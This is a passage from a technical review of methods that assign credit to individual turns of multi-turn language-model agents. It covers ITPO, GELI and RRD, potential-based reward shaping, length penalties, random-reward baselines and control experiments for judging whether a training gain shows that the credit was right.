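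Li and colleagues made TurnRD read the whole attempt because a model that reads only the past would give too little credit to preparation, such as picking up an object that becomes useful later. But a good predictor would already raise its estimate when the agent picks up the right object. The argument is strongest when the predictor is slow to raise its estimate, and cutting attempts short would show whether it is.

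### Telling the three causes apart

Later turns may get more credit because they matter more, because raters give more weight to the end of a conversation, or because the method favors later turns. No single test separates these explanations. Changing who judges and what the label measures works better. In the flight conversation, for example, the label could be a checked outcome, such as whether the customer ended up with the right booking at the right price.

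| Test | Late turns matter more | Raters overweight the ending | The method adds the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who didn't give the overall score judge each turn's contribution to a checked outcome | Contributions rise towards the end | No rise | No rise |
| Train the method on the checked outcome instead of ratings | Tilt remains | Tilt shrinks | Tilt remains |
| Train on computed labels that count all turns equally | Tilt disappears | Tilt disappears | Tilt remains |
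| Readers predict the checked outcome from the first half | They do poorly too | They predict it better than the user's rating | They do better than the method |

The computed labels come from a recovery test that uses no raters and mixes good and bad turns evenly across all positions. Late turns have no special importance in this test, so any remaining link between credit and position comes from the method. The researcher can then count the last turn twice in the labels and check whether its credit rises by the right amount. A method that passes both versions can detect a real late effect and does not produce a false one.

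The causes can also occur together. If switching from ratings to checked outcomes removes half of the tilt, the raters may account for that half. The computed labels then show whether the method causes any of the rest. Both versions need the same conversations and the same number of labels, because a predictor with fewer labels may be slower for that reason alone.

Even a measured causal effect may be less reliable for early turns. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared their credit for segments of mathematical reasoning with estimates from repeated continuations. The two agreed better towards the end of the reasoning, where they suggest the estimates may be more precise. Continuations from early points have further to run, and a length limit cut off many continuations, including some that would have reached the right answer. Researchers should therefore calculate the noise ceiling separately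 for early and late turns before blaming a method for poor agreement on early ones.

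## Does a better-trained agent show that the turn credit was right?

Turn rewards are meant for training, and many papers check them by training an agent on them and measuring whether it improves. Improvement alone doesn't show that the turn credit was right, because an agent can also improve on turn rewards that ignore what the turns say. Lee and colleagues do draw that conclusion, writing that if a reward function makes a language model more conversational, its rewards must contain "accurate, valuable signals".

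Crediting the right turn can help an agent learn. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to answer trivia questions with one Wikipedia search, so a normal attempt has a search turn and an answer turn. A program checks both. A working search earns 0.2 points, plus 0.5 if the results contain the answer, and further rewards depend on the final answer and its format. The agent's answer exactly matched the correct one 33% of the time when they merged all the rewards into one score for both turns, and 50% of the time when they gave the search rewards only to the search turn.

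The searches improved only slightly, with the results containing the answer in 79% of attempts, up from 74%, so most of the gain came from the answer turn. Under the merged score, that turn had earned reward for a good search even when the answer was wrong. The change also altered how much each reward counted, so assigning rewards to the right turns may not explain the whole gain. In this experiment, the turn rewards were known to be right, and the agent improved. Researchers who infer turn rewards have to reason in the opposite direction, from a better agent to correct credit.

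### Different credit, same best behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a result that weakens this inference. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state of a conversation. Add the change in potential at each turn to that turn's reward:

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(h_{t+1})-\Phi(h_t)$$

Over a conversation, the intermediate potentials cancel:

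$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t+\Phi(h_{T+1})-\Phi(h_1)$$

If the potential is 0 at the start and at every possible ending, the total reward stays the same, so an agent that maximises it has the same best behaviour under both sets of rewards.

In the flight conversation, a suitable potential turns the allocation that follows the content into the one that rises with position:

| | Turn 1: asks which booking | Turn 2: finds the right flight | Turn 3: states a wrong fee | Turn 4: corrects and confirms | Sum |
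|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the content | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Potential after the turn | 0.4 | −2.8 | −0.6 | 0 | |
| Change in potential | 0.4 | −3.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rises with position | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4 |

The same construction works for any two methods whose credits have equal totals in every conversation, as long as each credit depends only on the conversation so far. Two such methods can give every turn different credit and still lead a perfect learner to the same behaviour.

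*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other added reward may change the best behaviour unless more is known about the environment. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for each clarifying question could teach the agent to ask needless ones. Raw implicit rewards needn't preserve the total either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they leave the best behaviour unchanged.

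Real agents stop training long before they reach the best possible behaviour, and until then the potential affects how they learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how valuable each action is. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a potential close to the true expected outcome speeds up learning, while a terrible one can slow it down and waste exploration. Fast improvement is therefore some evidence that the turn credit was right, but that evidence depends on how long the training ran.

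The theorem, like the similar guarantee for RUDDER, doesn't cover GELI or two of the estimators that Wang and colleagues use, which ignore the credit of later turns. Without that later credit, misplaced credit can teach the agent the wrong behaviour permanently. A training gain is therefore better evidence that the credit was right than the theorem suggests, but other explanations for the gain remain.

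### Random weights in the tutoring test

Wang and colleagues included a baseline that does not use the conversation. It draws random shares that add up to 1 and multiplies each by the outcome. With four turns, the largest share averages 52%, so about half of the reward goes to one randomly chosen turn. Another baseline gives every turn the full outcome, and a third uses a language model to divide the outcome among the turns.

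The table gives the scores for two estimators, RLOO and GRPO. Both compare a turn's credit with that of the same-numbered turn in other conversations from the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the average of the others, while GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the spread.

| Credit | Tutoring, RLOO | Tutoring, GRPO | Writing, RLOO | Writing, GRPO | Medical, RLOO | Medical, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
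| Shared outcome | 21.82 | 21.41 | 35.34 | 37.28 | 61.22 | 61.67 |
| Random weights | 24.01 | 20.71 | 33.45 | 36.00 | 60.82 | 58.64 |
| Language-model judge | 22.59 | 22.57 | 37.20 | 37.15 | 62.03 | 60.56 |
| ITPO | 26.08 | 23.51 | 39.12 | 39.92 | 63.49 | 63.07 |
| Normalised ITPO | 29.33 | 26.83 | 39.59 | 37.86 | 66.14 | 68.66 |

In tutoring with RLOO, random weights beat both the shared outcome and the judge, but they did worse than both in the other five settings. A team that tested a new method only in tutoring with RLOO and got the same result could have concluded that the method assigns credit better than a language model does.

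Normalised ITPO beat random weights in all six settings, by 1.9 to 10.0 points. This is better evidence for its turn credit than its lead over the shared outcome, because normalised ITPO and random weights both divide the same outcome into positive shares.

The GRPO results also help with the worry that ITPO may have learned only which turn numbers tend to be good. Suppose a rule gives turn $k$ a fixed share $w_k$ of the outcome $R_i$, whatever the turn contains. If all the conversations have the same number of turns, GRPO removes the share again:

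$$\frac{w_kR_i-w_k\bar R}{w_k\,\mathrm{sd}(R)}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

Such a rule would train the agent exactly as the shared outcome does. Normalised ITPO beat the shared outcome under GRPO by 5.4 points in tutoring, 0.6 in writing and 7.0 in the medical task. Fixed position weights therefore probably don't explain its gains, but the length of a turn still could.

Length certainly affects the scores, which subtract a penalty for every token the agent writes. In tutoring with RLOO, ITPO and the shared outcome both reached 29.06% accuracy. ITPO scored 4.3 points higher only because its conversations were shorter, at 580 tokens instead of 1,440. Random weights reached 30.00% accuracy. Normalised ITPO reached 32.50%, but a little over half of its lead in score over the shared outcome also comes from shorter conversations. The published scores imply a deduction of about 5 points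 per thousand tokens, ten times the coefficient stated in the paper. With the stated coefficient, ITPO's lead over the shared outcome would shrink from 4.3 points to 0.4.

Shorter replies are better for a student, but they may not come from better turn credit. Wang and colleagues apply the length penalty to individual turns when they train a reward model, which could discourage long turns more directly than a penalty on the whole conversation. The per-turn penalty can't be the full explanation, because a competing method that also trains a reward model but uses its token rewards separately produced 1,540 tokens per conversation.

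### Agreement with experts and training results

The judge in the table is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, not Gemini 3.0 Pro, the model that came closest to the experts' choices. We therefore don't know whether Gemini's credit would have trained a better agent than ITPO's, and Qwen's lower training scores don't show that closer agreement with people is useless for training.

Only the two versions of ITPO have both an expert comparison and training results. They matched the experts almost equally often, yet their scores differed by 3.3 points in tutoring with RLOO and by 5.6 in the medical task with GRPO. Training depends on the size of the rewards, which a comparison of best and worst turns can't measure. ITPO without normalisation also trains on the shared outcome, weighted equally with its turn rewards, because it doesn't converge otherwise. The normalised version doesn't train on the shared outcome,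 so the two versions differ in both normalisation and the use of that outcome.

Wang and colleagues averaged 32 conversations per prompt when they tested each agent, but report no repeated training runs. Averaging reduces the noise in measuring one agent but doesn't show how much a second agent, trained the same way, would differ. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs would have a margin of error of 5.5 points. Random weights' lead of 2.2 points over the shared outcome could then easily be chance, and so could normalised ITPO's lead of 5.3 over random weights. Five runs of each method would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points. Still, normalised ITPO's advantage was consistent across six settings, so it is unlikely to be pure luck. It also beat the shared outcome in writing when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other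 base models.

### Models that improve on random rewards

Even if the weights that divide a conversation's outcome among its turns are random, the agent still gets more reward for successful conversations. Some models have improved even when the reward was unrelated to success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatically checked rewards, describes this result for single answers to mathematics problems. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer test.

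Researchers disagree about why training on random rewards can help. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) concludes that random rewards help only when the training prompts are narrow and the model already leans strongly towards the subject. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of the same model were trained on identical responses and identical random rewards in 16 paired repeats, but their results differed. Whether random rewards help therefore depends partly on the model.

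ITPO's tutoring problems come from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500, and its base model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. However, that base model was already instruction-trained, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little compared with the original. ITPO's results show no direct sign of the problem, but a run with random rewards would show whether it is present.

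Correct credit can also fail to improve an agent. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) studied agents that use tools over many turns and receive a reward only for the final state of a database or file system. Concentrating the reward on turns that made real progress trained agents as badly as concentrating it on random turns. Spreading it evenly worked best. Poor training results therefore don't prove that the credit was wrong, and a method that spreads credit widely may do well for that reason alone. Concentration may also explain why random weights, which put so much of the reward on one turn, usually did worse than the shared outcome.

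### Agents trained on video calls

GELI's results are the best evidence in dialogue that training can expose a bad reward function. Lee and colleagues trained the language model Llama 2 on several sets of turn rewards. Crowdworkers then read a dialogue history with replies from the different agents and marked which agents met each criterion. At the end, they said which chatbot they would talk to again. They could choose more than one, and they had only read its replies, not talked to it. The figures are percentages:

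| Source of the replies | Would talk to again, video calls | Would talk to again, SODA | Sensible, SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogue | 17 | 44 | 80 |
| Untrained Llama 2 | 28 | 66 | 90 |
| Trained on RRD rewards | 11 | 30 | 47 |
| Trained on faces only | 26 | 51 | 82 |
| Trained on GELI rewards | 42 | 70 | 88 |

None of the agents had trained on SODA, a collection of social dialogues written by GPT-3.5. In the video calls, the original replies came from people, and raters chose them less often than the untrained model's replies. Transcribed speech full of "uh huh" reads badly next to polished text, so the raters' choices partly reflect writing style.

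RRD and GELI predicted the ratings of whole conversations almost equally well, but the agents trained on them performed very differently. Training therefore revealed a weakness in RRD that the prediction error had missed. That weakness may not lie in the credit RRD gives to recorded turns. In the published example, the RRD agent's reply is crowded with "like" and "you know". The reward model may score ordinary turns reasonably well but overrate such phrases, and the agent may have learned to use them.

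GELI's gain also has more than one explanation. Its rewards may reflect what made conversations go well, or the agent may have learned to sound pleasant, since the reward model was trained partly on smiles. The largest gain in the video-call dialogues was in positivity, from 27% to 44%, which fits both explanations. On SODA, GELI led the untrained model by only 4 points on the final question. Lee and colleagues also trained each reward function and each agent only once. The three seeds in their results come from the human evaluation, so the reported uncertainty doesn't include differences between training runs.

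*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reports a new round of ratings with more agents to choose from. The order was the same, with 2% for RRD, 16% for the untrained model and 23% for GELI. The text-only version of LLM-GELI, in which o3-mini divides the rating among the turns without information about the listener, reached 20%. This version did significantly better than the untrained model on six of nine criteria, although its rewards were no higher for turns that the listener met with a happy face.

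One possible reason is that smiles are a poor guide to which turns deserve credit. Another is that o3-mini's prior training leads it to reward interesting, specific replies, whatever rating it has to divide. On SODA, the text-only version showed no significant improvement. In emotional-support dialogues, it improved on three criteria, including positivity, but raters found its replies less specific and less sensible than the untrained model's. Each agent also comes from a single training run.

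### Controls that make a training gain informative

The most useful control depends on which other explanation a researcher wants to exclude. Each of these changes keeps some properties of the original rewards and removes others:

| Control | What stays the same | What a similar gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the credits among the turns of each conversation | The total and the sizes of the credits | The gain doesn't depend on which turn gets which credit |
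| Exchange shares between conversations of equal length, keeping the turn numbers | The total and the pattern by position | Position explains the gain |
| Exchange the labels between conversations before dividing them | The method's general preferences about turns | The gain doesn't depend on the conversation's own label |
| Give completely random rewards | The prompts and the training procedure | The model improves without a useful reward |

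Shuffling a method's own credits is a stricter test than using random weights, because it also keeps their spread. In the flight conversation, a shuffle might give turns 1 to 4 credits of 4, 1, 0 and −1. One turn would still get most of the reward, but it would be the opening question. Exchanging ratings between conversations would be especially informative for LLM-GELI, because if o3-mini divided another conversation's rating and the agent improved just as much, the gain would come from o3-mini's own preferences.

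All versions need the same length penalty and additional rewards. *TRACE*, for example, adds its turn credit to the reward for a correct final answer. A fair control would keep the final-answer reward and shuffle only the turn credit.

Invented numbers illustrate how much a control can add. Suppose half of all redistribution methods are faithful, and 80% of the faithful methods and 40% of the unfaithful ones train a better agent than the shared outcome does. A method that passes this test then has a 67% chance of being faithful. Suppose the control also requires a method to beat its own shuffled credits. If the same 80% of faithful methods pass both tests but only 10% of unfaithful ones do, a method that passes both has an 89% chance of being faithful.

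A method that beats its shuffled version over several runs must be assigning credit to particular turns in a useful way. It could still be favoring short messages or pleasant wording, so checking whether the credit agrees with human judgments requires comparing it with those judgments. To test whether agreement improves training, a team could train agents on several sets of credit with known levels of agreement. This is feasible with a small model. Wang and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter agent on two H100 GPUs, with two more for the simulated user and the judge.
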